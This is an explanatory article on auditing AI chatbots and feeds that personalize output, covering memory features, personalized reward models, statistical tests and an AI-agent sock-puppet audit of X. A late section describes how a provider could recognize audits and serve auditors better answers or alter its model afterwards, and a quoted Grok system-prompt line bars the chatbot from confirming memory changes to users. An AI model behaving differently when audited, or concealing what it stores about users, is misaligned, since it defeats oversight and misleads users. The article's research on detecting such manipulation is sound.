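# Auditing AI systems that behave differently for each user

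## How one AI system comes to treat users differently

Many AI systems now give different people different output for the same request. Suppose Ruth and Daniel both ask Gemini, Google's chatbot, what kind of socks to buy. Ruth has let Gemini read her email, which contains a receipt for a marathon entry, and she gets a list of running socks. Daniel has connected nothing and gets general advice on wool and cotton. Venkatachary's *Building Personal Intelligence* (2026), Google's technical account of the feature, includes a case like Ruth's in a list of known faults, because a marathon runner may also want socks for the office.

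People ask chatbots about medicine, money and elections, so differences in the answers can matter. An audit examines a system's behavior against a stated question or standard, such as whether it gives men and women different salary advice. When a system treats users differently, an auditor can't just ask once and publish the result, because one user's answer doesn't show what another would get. The auditor therefore has to know where the differences come from.

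Differences in treatment come from personalization signals, meaning anything about a user that can change the output, such as a name, a location, a stored memory or past clicks. A video feed ranks its items largely by what a person has watched and clicked before. In a chatbot, software can give the model facts about the user as text along with the question. A developer can also train a second model to estimate what that user prefers and use its scores to steer the answers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google document the use of text in some detail. In the sources used here, scoring by individual preference appears only as a research method.

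### The path of a request

The language model inside a chatbot continues whatever text it receives. That text includes the user's message and the developer's instructions, called the system prompt. In *Personalized AI is rerunning the worst part of social media's playbook*, Bogen quotes a line from the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok that forbids Grok from ever confirming to a user that it has changed or forgotten a memory. This limits what users can find out about their own data.

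The model next gathers personal material. In Venkatachary's example, a user asks for restaurants near the hotel on a coming trip. The model searches the user's recent email for the trip, then looks for evidence of the user's tastes, such as old restaurant reservations. A person's mail and photos can far exceed what the model can read at once, even with room for a million tokens (word fragments). Google handles this with a step it calls context packing, in which software selects and condenses the pieces that seem to matter and puts them into the model's working memory. The model then writes one answer from all of this material.

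Account data can also affect answers. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT may use the name on the account if the user has let it refer to past chats. It may also use a remembered detail, such as location or diet, in a web search. Two users' answers can therefore differ because their searches returned different pages before the model began writing.

Many answers still don't change from user to user. ChatGPT searches a user's history only when some of it seems likely to help, and Google describes a similar check in Gemini. This makes auditing harder, because a fact in a user's account may change only one answer out of ten.

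### What the memory features do

Memory is the information that a chatbot keeps from earlier conversations and uses in later ones. In late 2026 ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all have it, but they store different things. ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, the user's standing instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the plan and region. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* gives the example of someone who once mentioned liking Thai food and may then get a different answer to "What should I have for lunch?" The older version of ChatGPT's memory keeps a list of separate items. The technology site Thurrott reported in June 2026 that the newer version continually updates a broader summary through a background process that OpenAI calls "dreaming".

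Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, saves separate topics during a conversation, so if a user mentions that a deadline has moved, the next chat starts with the new date. On paid plans, Claude can also search old chats, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. Gemini users can save facts by hand, such as "Remember that I don't own a car", an example from Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*. An optional feature, Personal Intelligence, adds material from Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Photos, Search, Maps and YouTube.

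The defaults matter because many people never open the settings. Claude's memory is on by default for individual subscribers and free users. Gemini's use of past chats was also on by default when Google announced it for Britain in *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK*. Its connections to Gmail, Photos and other services stay off until the user links them.

Users can see some of what went into an answer. ChatGPT may list sources under a reply, but OpenAI warns that the list may not show every factor and that the memory summary in the settings is also incomplete. Claude's settings list all the stored topics, and when Claude searches old chats, the search appears in the conversation. Gemini usually adds a label when it has used saved facts, though Google says the label is sometimes wrong. A ChatGPT user could not use these displays to show an auditor exactly why ChatGPT gave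 a particular answer.

All three products let a user run a rough comparison. ChatGPT has a temporary chat with an "Unpersonalized" setting, Claude can run a single chat with memory off, and Gemini has a button labeled "Try without personalization". Ruth could ask about socks with and without personalization and compare the answers. However, OpenAI may still use some context for safety in rare, high-risk situations, even when memory is off.

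### Personalized reward models

To train a chatbot on human judgments, developers have people compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A reward model learns from many of these picks to score any answer, and the developer then trains the chatbot to produce answers that score well. The reward model usually pools everyone's picks. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a question on which 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% the other. A system that always gives the majority's answer disappoints 49% of its users every time, while one that mixes the answers in proportion disappoints everyone about half the time.

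A personalized reward model scores answers by one user's estimated preferences instead of an average. A wholly separate model for each person would need far more comparisons than most people would ever supply, so researchers split the score into a shared part and a personal part:

r_u(x, y) = Σ_k w_uk φ_k(x, y)

Here x is the prompt, y a possible answer and u the user. Each feature φ_k is a number for how much of some quality the answer has, and it is the same for every user. The weight w_uk is how much user u cares about that quality. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) set out an early form of the idea. In 2025, three papers presented essentially the same design at about the same time: one by Barreto and colleagues, *LoRe* by Bose, Xiong and colleagues, and *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*.

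Suppose Ruth and Daniel both ask whether to run on a sore knee, and each possible answer is scored for directness and caution. Answer A tells them to run gently and stop if the pain grows. It scores 0.9 for directness and 0.2 for caution. Answer B tells them to see a physiotherapist before they run at all. It scores 0.3 for directness and 0.8 for caution. Ruth weights directness at 0.7 and caution at 0.3, while Daniel weights directness at 0.2 and caution at 0.8.

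| | Answer A (0.9, 0.2) | Answer B (0.3, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth (0.7, 0.3) | 0.63 + 0.06 = 0.69 | 0.21 + 0.24 = 0.45 |
| Daniel (0.2, 0.8) | 0.18 + 0.16 = 0.34 | 0.06 + 0.64 = 0.70 |

Ruth gets A and Daniel gets B, from one model with one set of features.

In practice, training sets both the weights and the features, and the learned features have no names. Researchers turn the gap between two scores into a probability, P(u prefers A to B) = σ(r_u(A) − r_u(B)), where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Ruth's gap of 0.24 gives a 56% chance that she would pick A. Training adjusts the features and weights together until these probabilities fit the choices of the raters (the people who compared the answers). For a new user, the developer freezes the features and fits only that person's weights. Barreto and colleagues found that about 30 ranked pairs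 were enough, but most of their tests, including this one, used synthetic users. Each of these users liked or disliked 13 computable properties of a text, such as its length or number of adverbs.

Real people have proved harder to fit. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) divided each user's weights into a population term and a personal deviation. They used two collections of real comparisons, PRISM (1,500 participants across 75 countries) and Community Alignment (15,000 in five). In a sample of 200 Community Alignment users, deleting the personal terms changed accuracy on unseen comparisons by less than a tenth of a percentage point, well within the noise. For new users, weights fitted to five comparisons predicted slightly worse than the population's weights. Personalizing the weights gave no reliable gain on PRISM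 either.

The method finds individual preferences when they are strong. When Eldagla and colleagues planted opposing preferences in the PRISM data, accuracy rose from 0.54 to about 0.83. They acknowledge that they may have missed weaker preferences, or ones that their features do not encode. They also explain why Bose and colleagues had reported much higher accuracy. The data-preparation code formatted rejected answers differently from chosen ones, so the model could tell them apart by stray brackets and quotation marks. Once this was fixed, accuracy fell from about 0.98 to about 0.59.

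*Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) reports a similar result from recommendation data. Giving each user somebody else's fitted parameters changed ROUGE-L scores, which measure word overlap from 0 to 1, by at most 0.0008. So in these experiments, nearly all of the model's performance came from the shared part, which a developer builds once for everybody.

### What the developer still decides for everyone

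A collective choice is a value-laden decision that a developer makes once and shapes every user's version of the system. Several collective choices remain even when the system is personalized, whether through memory or reward weights.

The list of features limits which preferences a user's weights can express. Suppose a third answer to the knee question has the same scores as A but also recommends a sponsor's knee brace. No feature measures sponsorship, so the two answers tie for every user, and Ruth could not express her objection however many pairs she ranked. The rules for the weights also limit what users can express. Bose and colleagues allow no negative weights and make each user's weights sum to 1. If directness and caution were the only features, a user who dislikes caution could set its weight to zero but could not make it count against an answer.

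Developers also decide which facts about a user should affect the system's answers. Anthropic keeps health, race, religious belief, politics and gender identity out of Claude's memory unless the user opts in. Venkatachary writes that Gemini is meant to avoid unprompted assumptions about sensitive matters such as health, though it will discuss them if the user asks. These choices suit some people better than others. A diabetic who often asks for recipes, for example, might well want their health to affect the answers from the start.

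An AI system can have limits that users cannot change. For example, Claude does not save government ID numbers, criminal history or immigration status to memory, even when the user asks it to. A reward model could have similar limits. Barreto and colleagues point out that developers can add handcrafted features for agreed measures such as safety and factuality. If the developer also fixed the weight on such a feature, a user's rankings would not change it.

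The system also needs a default for users it knows nothing about. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wants ChatGPT to have a "fairly center-of-the-road, middle stance" that users can push toward "super woke" or conservative, according to CJR's *Your Chatbot’s Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026). OpenAI has to decide where that middle is. In a reward model, the obvious default is the average of the known users' weights. If half the raters resemble Ruth and half resemble Daniel, the average weights are 0.45 and 0.55, and the cautious answer B outscores A by 0.575 to 0.515. With three Ruths for every Daniel, the average weights become 0.575 and 0.425, and A outscores B by 0.60 to 0.51, so a new user gets A.

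That makes the choice of raters a collective choice as well, and Barreto and colleagues work out how much it matters. Their result limits how far a model's error on its training data can differ from its error across the whole population. With m raters who each supply n comparisons, and with m large, the limit is roughly proportional to

√((V_within / n + V_between) / m)

V_within is how much the model's error varies, on average, between comparisons by the same rater. V_between is how much the average error varies between raters. Extra comparisons from the same people shrink only the first term, so reducing the rest of the possible error takes more raters. Under the formula, a fixed budget is best spent on one comparison each from as many people as possible. The formula also assumes that the raters are a random draw from the people the model will serve, so adding ten thousand volunteers from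 one country would not make the raters representative of a product's users worldwide.

Outsiders rarely see the features, the weights or the list of raters. They usually have black-box access, meaning they can give the system inputs and see its outputs but not its internals. The easiest test they can run is a stateless query, a question to a model with no account, memory or history attached. This is a reasonable way to find out what an unknown user gets from the model, but it cannot show how much Ruth's memories change her answers from that default, or which of her signals cause the change. Bogen makes the same complaint about AI testing in general, arguing that evaluators typically examine the model in isolation, while the risks of a personalized system arise from the model together with what it has accumulated about the user.

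## What an audit of differing treatment has to measure

To find out how much Ruth's memories change the answers she gets, an auditor should ideally compare her with a user who is like her in every way except for the memories. Two users, real or invented, who differ only in the signal being tested are called a counterfactual pair. The auditor then has to decide how big a difference in their answers must be before it counts, and whether anyone should object to it.

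### A test for pairs of users

Cen and Shah (2021), in *Regulating algorithmic filtering on social media*, give a general procedure for auditing feeds. It covers any rule that requires the algorithm to behave similarly under x and x′ for every pair (x, x′) in a set S. Here x is everything the platform uses to choose one user's feed, such as past clicks and friends, and x′ is the same kinds of information about another user. One of their examples is a ban on ads that depend on sexual orientation, for which S would contain pairs of users who differ only in that respect. Another is a rule that medical articles about COVID-19 must be similar for left-leaning and right-leaning users. The users can be hypothetical, so the auditor needs only black-box access and no personal data.

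"Similarly" needs a definition. Cen and Shah treat a feed as m items that the algorithm draws at random from a probability distribution. A list of r numbers, θ(x), fixes the shape of that distribution for the first user, and θ(x′) does so for the second. Suppose each item has a score for how strongly it favors vaccination, and the scores follow a bell curve of known width. Then θ is just the center of the curve, and r is 1. The auditor sees the items but not θ, and has to choose between two hypotheses:

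H₀: θ(x) = θ(x′)

H₁: θ(x) ≠ θ(x′)

If H₀ is true, both feeds come from the same distribution and any difference between them is luck. The auditor estimates the two lists from the two feeds and calls the estimates θ̃ and θ̃′. The platform fails on this pair if

(θ̃ − θ̃′)ᵀ I(θ̃) (θ̃ − θ̃′) ≥ (2/m) χ²_r(1 − ε)

The left side is a squared gap between the estimates. The raised T turns a column of numbers into a row, so the multiplication gives a single number. I(θ̃) is the Fisher information, which measures how much information one item gives about θ. It is large when items cluster tightly, because even a small gap is then noticeable.

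On the right, ε is the false alarm rate that the auditor will accept. χ²_r(1 − ε) is a cutoff from the chi-squared distribution, which describes the sum of r squared standard normal variables. Such a sum stays below the cutoff with probability 1 − ε. The factor of 2 appears because both estimates contain error, and we divide by m because longer feeds give smaller errors.

Suppose Ruth and Daniel each get a feed of 100 items, the scores have a variance of 1, and ε is 0.05. The estimates are the average scores of the two feeds. The Fisher information is 1 divided by the variance, or 1, and the chi-squared cutoff is 3.84. The platform fails if the squared gap between the averages is at least (2/100) × 3.84 = 0.0768, which means a gap of at least about 0.277. If Ruth's feed averages 0.50, the platform fails when Daniel's averages 0.20 but passes when his averages 0.25.

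### What a pass means for users' decisions

Regulators care about feeds because they can affect what people do, such as whether they get vaccinated. An auditor can't observe those decisions, so Cen and Shah look for a guarantee that doesn't depend on observing them. In their model, the difference between x and x′ can affect a user's decisions only through the feed, so the decisions contain no more information about that difference than the feed does. If an auditor can't tell the two feeds apart with a good test, nobody could tell from a person's decisions which feed that person had seen.

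Their method uses the estimator with the smallest variance among those that are right on average. They describe this estimator as the "most gullible user", someone who takes from the feed exactly what it implies. A stubborn person, who believes the same thing whatever the feed contains, and someone who only skims the headlines both react less. If the most gullible user would end up with much the same beliefs after either feed, other users should too.

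The theorem guarantees only that, as feeds become very long, a platform that treats a pair alike will fail with probability at most ε. It does not limit how large a difference can pass. In the example with 100 items, a platform with a true gap of 0.2 would pass about 71% of the time. With 1,000 items in each feed, the cutoff falls to 0.088, and a platform with the same gap would almost certainly fail. Someone who scrolls through thousands of items a month could therefore be affected by a gap that a short audit misses.

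The cutoff also depends on how varied the feeds are. If the variance of the scores is 4 instead of 1, the averages can differ by up to 0.554 before the platform fails. Cen and Shah see this as a benefit, because a platform can pass by mixing more viewpoints into each feed. They show that this need not cost the platform anything if, for example, its revenue depends only on the average. But the gap in averages would remain, even if that gap was what a regulator objected to.

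### Total variability between users

Huleihel and Refael (2024), in *Mathematical Framework for Online Social Media Auditing*, object that this procedure ignores time by treating a feed as independent draws from a fixed distribution. A platform could therefore comply during the test and stop afterwards. Their framework tracks feeds over a period and lets each item depend on the one before it, so each user has a table of probabilities for the next item given the current one.

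Here is a small example with only two kinds of item, fitness videos and news:

| Current item | Ruth's next item (fitness, news) | Daniel's next item (fitness, news) | Sum of the differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.4 |
| News | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.2 |

The pair's score is the larger sum, 0.4. The total variability is the average score over all the pairs:

V = (1/N) Σ_(i,j) max_ℓ ‖Q_i(ℓ) − Q_j(ℓ)‖₁

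N is the number of pairs, and Q_i(ℓ) is the row of probabilities for user i after an item of kind ℓ. The bars with the subscript 1 mean the sum of the absolute differences between corresponding entries in two rows.

The auditor then sets two tolerances, ε₁ and a larger ε₂. These are amounts of difference, unlike Cen and Shah's ε, which is an error rate. With high probability, the platform passes if V is at most ε₁ and fails if V is at least ε₂. If V falls between them, neither result is guaranteed. A regulator can therefore permit small differences, whereas Cen and Shah's hypothesis H₀ is exact equality. The disadvantage is that the test needs a lot of data, because each kind of item has to appear many times in the feeds. The rarest kind therefore largely determines how long the audit takes.

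The two approaches also differ on averages. Huleihel and Refael argue that auditing for the most gullible user may mean auditing for someone more gullible than any real person, which would produce too many alarms. Cen and Shah test individual pairs because a good average can hide bad results for a minority. Suppose 95 of 100 pairs score 0 and five score 0.8. The average is 0.04, which passes if ε₁ is 0.05. If those five pairs were the only ones involving disabled users, the audit would have missed the group that most needed checking. Huleihel and Refael say their methods can also be applied to the worst case, so an auditor could report both the average and the largest score.

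### The assumptions on a live platform

Cen and Shah ran no experiments, and several of their assumptions would be hard to meet in practice. The auditor must first choose a family of distributions to describe the feeds. Suppose the family describes only a feed's average political leaning. Ruth gets only centrist articles, while half of Daniel's come from the far left and half from the far right. The averages match, so the platform passes. A richer family would reveal the difference, but the auditor would have to estimate more numbers. Cen and Shah advise auditors to try several families and compare the results.

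The items must also be independent, but real feeds often contain several posts about the same event. If 100 items were 20 groups of five near-copies, the auditor would have only about 20 items' worth of information. A platform that treated Ruth and Daniel alike would exceed the 0.277 cutoff about 38% of the time instead of 5%. The theorem also assumes very long feeds, so the false-alarm rate is approximate even with independent items.

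The hardest assumption to meet is that the auditor can submit any input. To test a live platform with two click histories that differ in one place, an outsider has to create accounts and build up the histories by using them, and the accounts may come to differ in other ways as the platform shows them different items. A regulator that could make the platform run its algorithm on chosen inputs would avoid this problem. Chatbots are easier to audit in one respect, because an auditor can write an invented fact about the user into the prompt.

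### Telling a real difference from noise

A chatbot can give different answers to the same question because software picks each word partly at random. The noise floor is how much answers differ when the same user asks the same question twice. If Ruth's answer differs from Daniel's no more than her own answers differ from each other, the auditor has no evidence that the chatbot treats the two users differently. An audit of chatbots' election answers, described in a later section, also used repeated answers.

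Free text has no obvious θ to estimate, so Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, compare whole sets of answers. They collect k answers to the original prompt and k to a changed one, then use software to score how close each pair of answers is in meaning. They then compare the scores for pairs within the first set, which show the noise floor, with the scores for pairs that take one answer from each set.

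To judge whether the gap could be due to chance, they repeatedly shuffle all 2k answers, split them into two random groups and measure the gap between the groups. If 9 of 999 shuffles give a gap at least as large as the real one, the p-value is (1 + 9)/(1 + 999) = 0.01, so a gap that large would be rare if the change to the prompt had no effect.

In one experiment, GPT-4 answered a healthcare question before and after an instruction to act in some role was added to the prompt. The measured effect was 0.22 for "doctor" and 0.32 for "comedian". Only the comedian's effect was statistically significant, so an auditor who reported the 0.22 as a difference would have been reporting something that chance could explain. Changes were also harder to detect in longer prompts, which could be a problem for audits of memory features, since these can add a lot of text to a prompt. The test detects only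 differences that affect the similarity scores, so it might rate two answers as almost identical even if they recommend different brands of knee brace.

An auditor can also measure one feature of each answer, such as the salary that a chatbot tells a job applicant to ask for. Suppose the figure varies from answer to answer with a standard deviation of $5,000, and a stored memory shifts the average by $500. That is a shift of 0.1 standard deviations. For an 80% chance of detecting a shift of d standard deviations at the 5% significance level, the number of independent answers needed in each condition is

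n = 2(1.960 + 0.842)² / d²

With d = 0.1, the auditor needs about 1,570 answers per condition, or about 3,140 in all. Detecting a shift of $2,500 takes only about 63 answers per condition.

Many tests use far fewer repeats. A simulation in *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) found that with three repeats per condition, a standard test reliably detects only differences of about 3.5 standard deviations. In the salary example, that would be more than $17,000. With ten repeats, it detects differences of about 1.3 standard deviations. In the same simulation, a simpler rule based on the range of the repeated results became less sensitive as repeats were added, because the range tends to grow with the number of results.

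An auditor who wants to know about salary advice in general needs to ask many different questions, not one question 1,570 times, because the memory might matter for a nurse's question and not for a welder's. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) distinguishes the noise between repeated answers to the same question from the noise due to the choice of questions. Both matter in a worked example from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), where going from one answer per question to ten reduced the smallest detectable difference between two models from 13.2% to 7.5%. If repeated answers were the only source of noise, it would have fallen to about 4.2%.

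*The Dice Roll Method* (2026) warns that ordinary sample-size formulas can mislead when answers are related in this way. It recommends instead simulating the planned audit with a statistical model that allows for the dependence.

An audit that finds no difference should report the smallest difference it could have reliably detected. *Memory Canonicalization* (2026), a pilot study of chatbot memory, does this. One change in procedure moved the main score by 0.009, but with 172 measurements the study could reliably detect only changes of about 0.033 or more. It would have needed 10 to 15 times as many measurements to reliably detect a change of 0.009.

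### Effects that cancel and false alarms

Even a very large sample can miss a difference if the auditor averages over the wrong people. Suppose a chatbot gives salary advice to equal numbers of men and women, with and without a stored memory that the user has children:

| | No memory of children | Memory of children | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | $60,000 | $62,000 | +$2,000 |
| Women | $60,000 | $58,000 | −$2,000 |
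| Everyone | $60,000 | $60,000 | $0 |

The pooled effect (the average over all users) is zero, even though the memory changes the advice for both groups. Collecting more answers would only make the auditor more certain that it is zero. A study of X, which the next section describes, found effects that cancelled in this way. Huleihel and Refael's total variability would not cancel, because it averages distances, which are never negative. But it can dilute a large difference that affects few people, as the example of the five pairs showed.

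Testing each subgroup separately, the obvious remedy, raises the chance of a false alarm. If a chatbot treats everyone alike and the tests are independent, an auditor who tests 20 subgroups at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Cen and Shah's procedure has the same problem because its false-alarm rate, ε, applies to each pair, but the platform fails if any pair fails. With 100 independent pairs and ε set at 5%, a platform that followed the rule would fail more than 99% of the time.

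They suggest that the auditor instead tolerate failures in a set share of the pairs. If the auditor allowed failures in up to 10 of the 100 pairs, a perfectly compliant platform would fail the audit only about 1% of the time. But the auditor would also excuse real violations in a few pairs.

Rauba and colleagues use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 20 subgroups, each test would have to meet a level of 0.25% instead of 5%. Detecting a shift of 0.1 standard deviations in each subgroup would then take about 2,990 answers per condition, or roughly 120,000 in all. An auditor with a smaller budget has to choose a few subgroups, and should do so before seeing the results. Otherwise the auditor could test many subgroups and report only the one that stood out by chance.

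### Which differences are warranted

None of these tests can show whether a difference is wrong. If Ruth has a knee injury on record and Daniel doesn't, a chatbot probably should give them different advice about running. Whoever writes the set S makes a value judgment about which users ought to get similar treatment.

Medicine sometimes provides an agreed standard. Rauba and colleagues tested advice on heart disease against British clinical guidelines. They changed some details that should not affect the advice, such as the patient's name, and others that should, such as cholesterol levels that put the patient in a different risk group.

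The choice of model depended on how often the user would accept unwarranted changes. When the user allowed them 1% of the time, Phi-3 caught more of the warranted changes than any other model. At 5%, Mistral-7B did better. The person running the test must specify which details should matter.

The auditor also needs pairs that should get different answers. An audit that looks only for unwarranted differences would pass a chatbot that ignored cholesterol, because the chatbot would treat both members of every pair alike.

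Politics has no equivalent of a clinical guideline. For example, under Cen and Shah's rule, articles with medical advice on COVID-19 should be similar for left-leaning and right-leaning users. A supporter could argue that the facts about a vaccine don't depend on how someone votes. An opponent could reply that people are more likely to read advice from outlets they already trust, so different articles might inform both groups better. An audit could measure how different the articles are, and perhaps whether they disagree on the facts, but this would not settle which policy is right.

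An auditor faces similar choices in defining a single pair of users. To test for discrimination by sexual orientation, the auditor could change only the orientation field in a profile. But a platform might infer orientation from the groups a person joins or the pages they follow, and the test would miss discrimination that works through these proxies. Cen and Shah note that an auditor can change the proxies as well. The two users may then also differ in their interests, which many people would accept as a reason for showing them different items.

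### When the system can adapt to the audit

So far we have assumed that the auditor receives the same treatment as an ordinary user with the same signals. But a company that can recognize an audit could give the auditor better answers than it gives the public. It could also change the system once the audit is over.

In *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024), Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues study a company that may replace its model after an audit, provided the new model repeats every answer the auditor has already seen. They prove that if the company's models are flexible enough to fit any data, no way of choosing questions protects the auditor better than picking them at random, because the audited answers put no limit on the model's other answers. The proof covers only yes-or-no outputs, such as loan decisions. It doesn't cover the free text that language models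 produce, but these models are also very flexible, so auditing them is unlikely to be easier.

A company might also alter its answers during the audit. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) calculates that changing a few answers can be enough to hide unequal treatment, and proposes a protocol that stops the company from fitting its changes to the auditor's questions. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) considers an auditor who already has a rough idea of what honest answers would look like and can use it to spot implausible ones, which helps only if that idea is correct.

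These papers describe what a dishonest company could do but don't show that dishonesty is common. They do give reason to trust a passed audit less. According to *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023), an audit through a single interface that the platform controls shows only that the interface complies. A failed audit is stronger evidence because a company has little reason to fake unequal treatment, but it could still be a false alarm.

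Godinot and colleagues conclude that regulators should have more than black-box access. An auditor with only black-box access can still compare the official interface's answers with those that ordinary accounts receive, and can repeat the test without warning after the results are public.

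## Fake accounts on live platforms

Auditors often test a live platform from outside by using sock-puppet accounts, which they control and present as ordinary users. They create several accounts, give each a profile and a way of behaving, record what the platform shows each one, and compare the results.

### From landlords to platforms

The method grew out of tests for racial discrimination. In the 1970s, economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed audit studies to measure how landlords treated people of different races. Later researchers sent employers pairs of equivalent résumés, one from an "Emily" and one from a "Lakisha", and compared the responses. In *Auditing Algorithms* (2014), Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues proposed testing internet platforms the same way, with computer programs posing as users.

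They compared fake accounts, or sock puppets, with four other audit designs: reading the platform's code, surveying its users, downloading its pages in bulk and paying people to act as testers. Sock puppets give the auditor the most control. An auditor can create accounts that pose as people who are poor or have HIV, for example, whereas real users may not want to discuss these things with a researcher.

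Sandvig and colleagues nevertheless doubted that the design would often be workable. Fake accounts break most platforms' rules, and in 2014 they also seemed likely to break American computer-crime law. The researchers favored paid human testers, who would do much the same things at less legal risk. They also asked how much false data an auditor can feed into an algorithm before changing its behavior, though on a very large platform the effect is probably tiny.

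### Separating the profile from the behavior

In audits that sent people to meet landlords or employers, any two testers differed in more ways than their race, so researchers couldn't be sure which difference had mattered. Sock puppets can have the same problem.

Suppose an auditor creates one account for a 25-year-old who likes posts about running, and another for a 60-year-old who likes posts about politics. Political posts make up 10% of the first account's feed and 30% of the second's. Two very different platforms could produce this result:

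| Account | Platform that responds only to age | Platform that responds only to likes |
|---|---|---|
| Age 25, likes running | 10% | 10% |
| Age 60, likes politics | 30% | 30% |
| Age 60, likes running | 30% | 10% |

The auditor has only the accounts in the top two rows, and they can't distinguish the platforms. The account in the bottom row would.

Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, argue that most earlier audits had this flaw. They define the quantity that an auditor should measure instead:

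Δ_π(s₁, s₀) = E[Y | S = s₁, π] − E[Y | S = s₀, π]

Here π is the account's policy, a rule for how it reacts to any post. S is a signal the platform can see, such as a birth date, and s₁ and s₀ are two values of it. Y is the outcome, such as the share of political posts in the feed, and E is the average. In the example, Δ_π for the running fan is the bottom row minus the top row. It is 20 percentage points on the platform that responds to age and zero on the other.

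Two accounts that follow the same policy can still click differently. If a platform shows older users more political posts, an account that likes half of the political posts it sees will like more of them when it displays an older age, and the platform may then show it even more. Δ_π includes this feedback, so it measures the signal's total effect for a person of a given character, which may be much larger than the algorithm's initial response.

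### An experiment on X

Morosini and colleagues tested the idea on X, formerly Twitter, from November 5, 2024, the day of the US presidential election, to November 28. They wrote 14 personas, each describing a person's age, gender, race, education, location and politics. They took the demographic details from census data and the politics from the Pew Research Center's classification of American voters. For each post in an account's feed, software sent the post and the account's persona to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model. The model's output determined whether the account liked the post, followed its author, read the replies or ignored it. The accounts never posted anything, which limited their effect on real users.

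The plan was to run 80 accounts for each persona, or 1,120 in all. Twenty would display the persona's own details, 20 a different age, 20 a different gender and 20 a different location. The description given to GPT-4o stayed the same, so an account with a birth date that made it 70 might still behave like a persona in its thirties. X received the age as a birth date and could infer gender from the display name and location from the IP address.

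The paper's headline figure of 1,120 accounts is the number planned. Of these, 294 failed verification at registration, and the other 826 ran for a median of 12 days and logged more than 200,000 exposures to posts.

### What the algorithm amplified

Each account spent half its sessions on X's For You feed, which an algorithm selects and ranks, and half on the Following feed, which shows posts from followed accounts with the newest first. The amplification ratio compares the two:

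A = (r_FY / r_FOL − 1) × 100%

r_FY is the average share of some kind of post in For You, and r_FOL is its average share in Following. A ratio of zero means that the shares are equal.

| Kind of post | Share in Following | Amplification | Implied share in For You |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 38.0% | +14.2% | 43.4% |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23.3% | 18.4% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6.1% | 6.1% |
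| Polarizing | 14.0% | +32.3% | 18.5% |
| Toxic | 3.9% | +39.2% | 5.4% |

All of these differences are statistically significant except the one for left-leaning posts. The differences are smaller than the percentages can make them sound. An account that moved from Following to For You would see about 15 more toxic posts in every thousand.

The averages also combine very different results for left- and right-leaning accounts. For You amplified toxic posts by 80.3% for left-leaning accounts, while the change for right-leaning accounts was −4.0%, which could be due to chance. X had no field for ideology, so it could learn an account's politics only from its activity and whom it followed.

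For You amplified right-leaning posts by about the same amount for left-leaning accounts (22.3%) as for right-leaning ones (24.5%). It reduced left-leaning posts by 17.0% for right-leaning accounts and barely changed them for left-leaning accounts. These results only partly support the common worry that feeds show people more of what they already agree with.

These results don't show that X's ranking favors toxic posts as such. For You includes posts from accounts that the user doesn't follow, so the ratio measures the whole effect of switching feeds. The agents may also have contributed by opening the replies to 57% of posts, which few people would do. If GPT-4o tended to open the replies when a post would have angered a left-leaning persona, X might have treated this as a sign of interest and shown the agents more such posts. The comparison also includes only eight left-leaning and six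 right-leaning personas, so a few unusual ones could have strongly affected it.

### Changing one signal at a time

To measure the effect of age, gender and location, Morosini and colleagues subtracted each account's Following share from its For You share and compared the differences across accounts with the same persona. They did this for the five kinds of post in the table and for posts by authors with large followings.

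Averaged over all personas, the signals had little effect. Two of the 18 average effects were significant at the 5% level. Displaying an older age increased the gap for toxic posts by 0.80 percentage points, and displaying a more urban location reduced the gap for polarizing posts by 1.60 points. Neither effect remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

The results were different when Morosini and colleagues estimated the effects for each persona separately. For all six outcomes, a joint test rejected the hypothesis that the changes had no effect on any persona. Of the 252 individual effects (14 personas, three signals and six outcomes), 26 were significant at the 5% level, compared with about 13 expected by chance alone. They conclude that X does respond to these signals, but in different directions for different users, so the effects cancel in the average.

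Effects in opposite directions, combined with no consistent effect of gender in the pooled analysis, suggest that the response depends on the persona. The opposite directions alone would not prove this, because the experiment changed some personas from male to female and others from female to male. A platform that showed all men more political posts would therefore also produce effects in both directions. But the pooled analysis accounted for the direction of each change, so it should have detected a consistent effect of this kind.

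Morosini and colleagues call the persona-level analysis exploratory. About half of the 26 significant effects could be false positives, and there is no way to tell which ones. Failed registrations left about 15 accounts per persona and condition instead of 20. With groups this small, the usual methods tend to understate the uncertainty. That matters most for the two weaker joint results, on polarizing posts (p = 0.022) and right-leaning posts (p = 0.011). The other four had p-values below 0.001.

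If GPT-4o likes too many posts for a given persona, it does so for every copy of that persona, so this constant error cancels when we subtract one copy's result from another's. An error that varied with the posts each copy saw might remain.

All the accounts were new and averaged about 295 logged reactions each. X may rely more on a birth date when it knows little else about a user, so age could matter less for someone who joined ten years ago. Left-leaning posts were 21.7% rarer in For You on an account's first day but 6.2% rarer over the first week, a difference that was no longer statistically significant. A one-day audit would have found a bias against left-leaning posts that the longer audit could not confirm. The audit also ran in the month after a presidential election, which is not a typical month for political posts.

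### Audits of YouTube and TikTok

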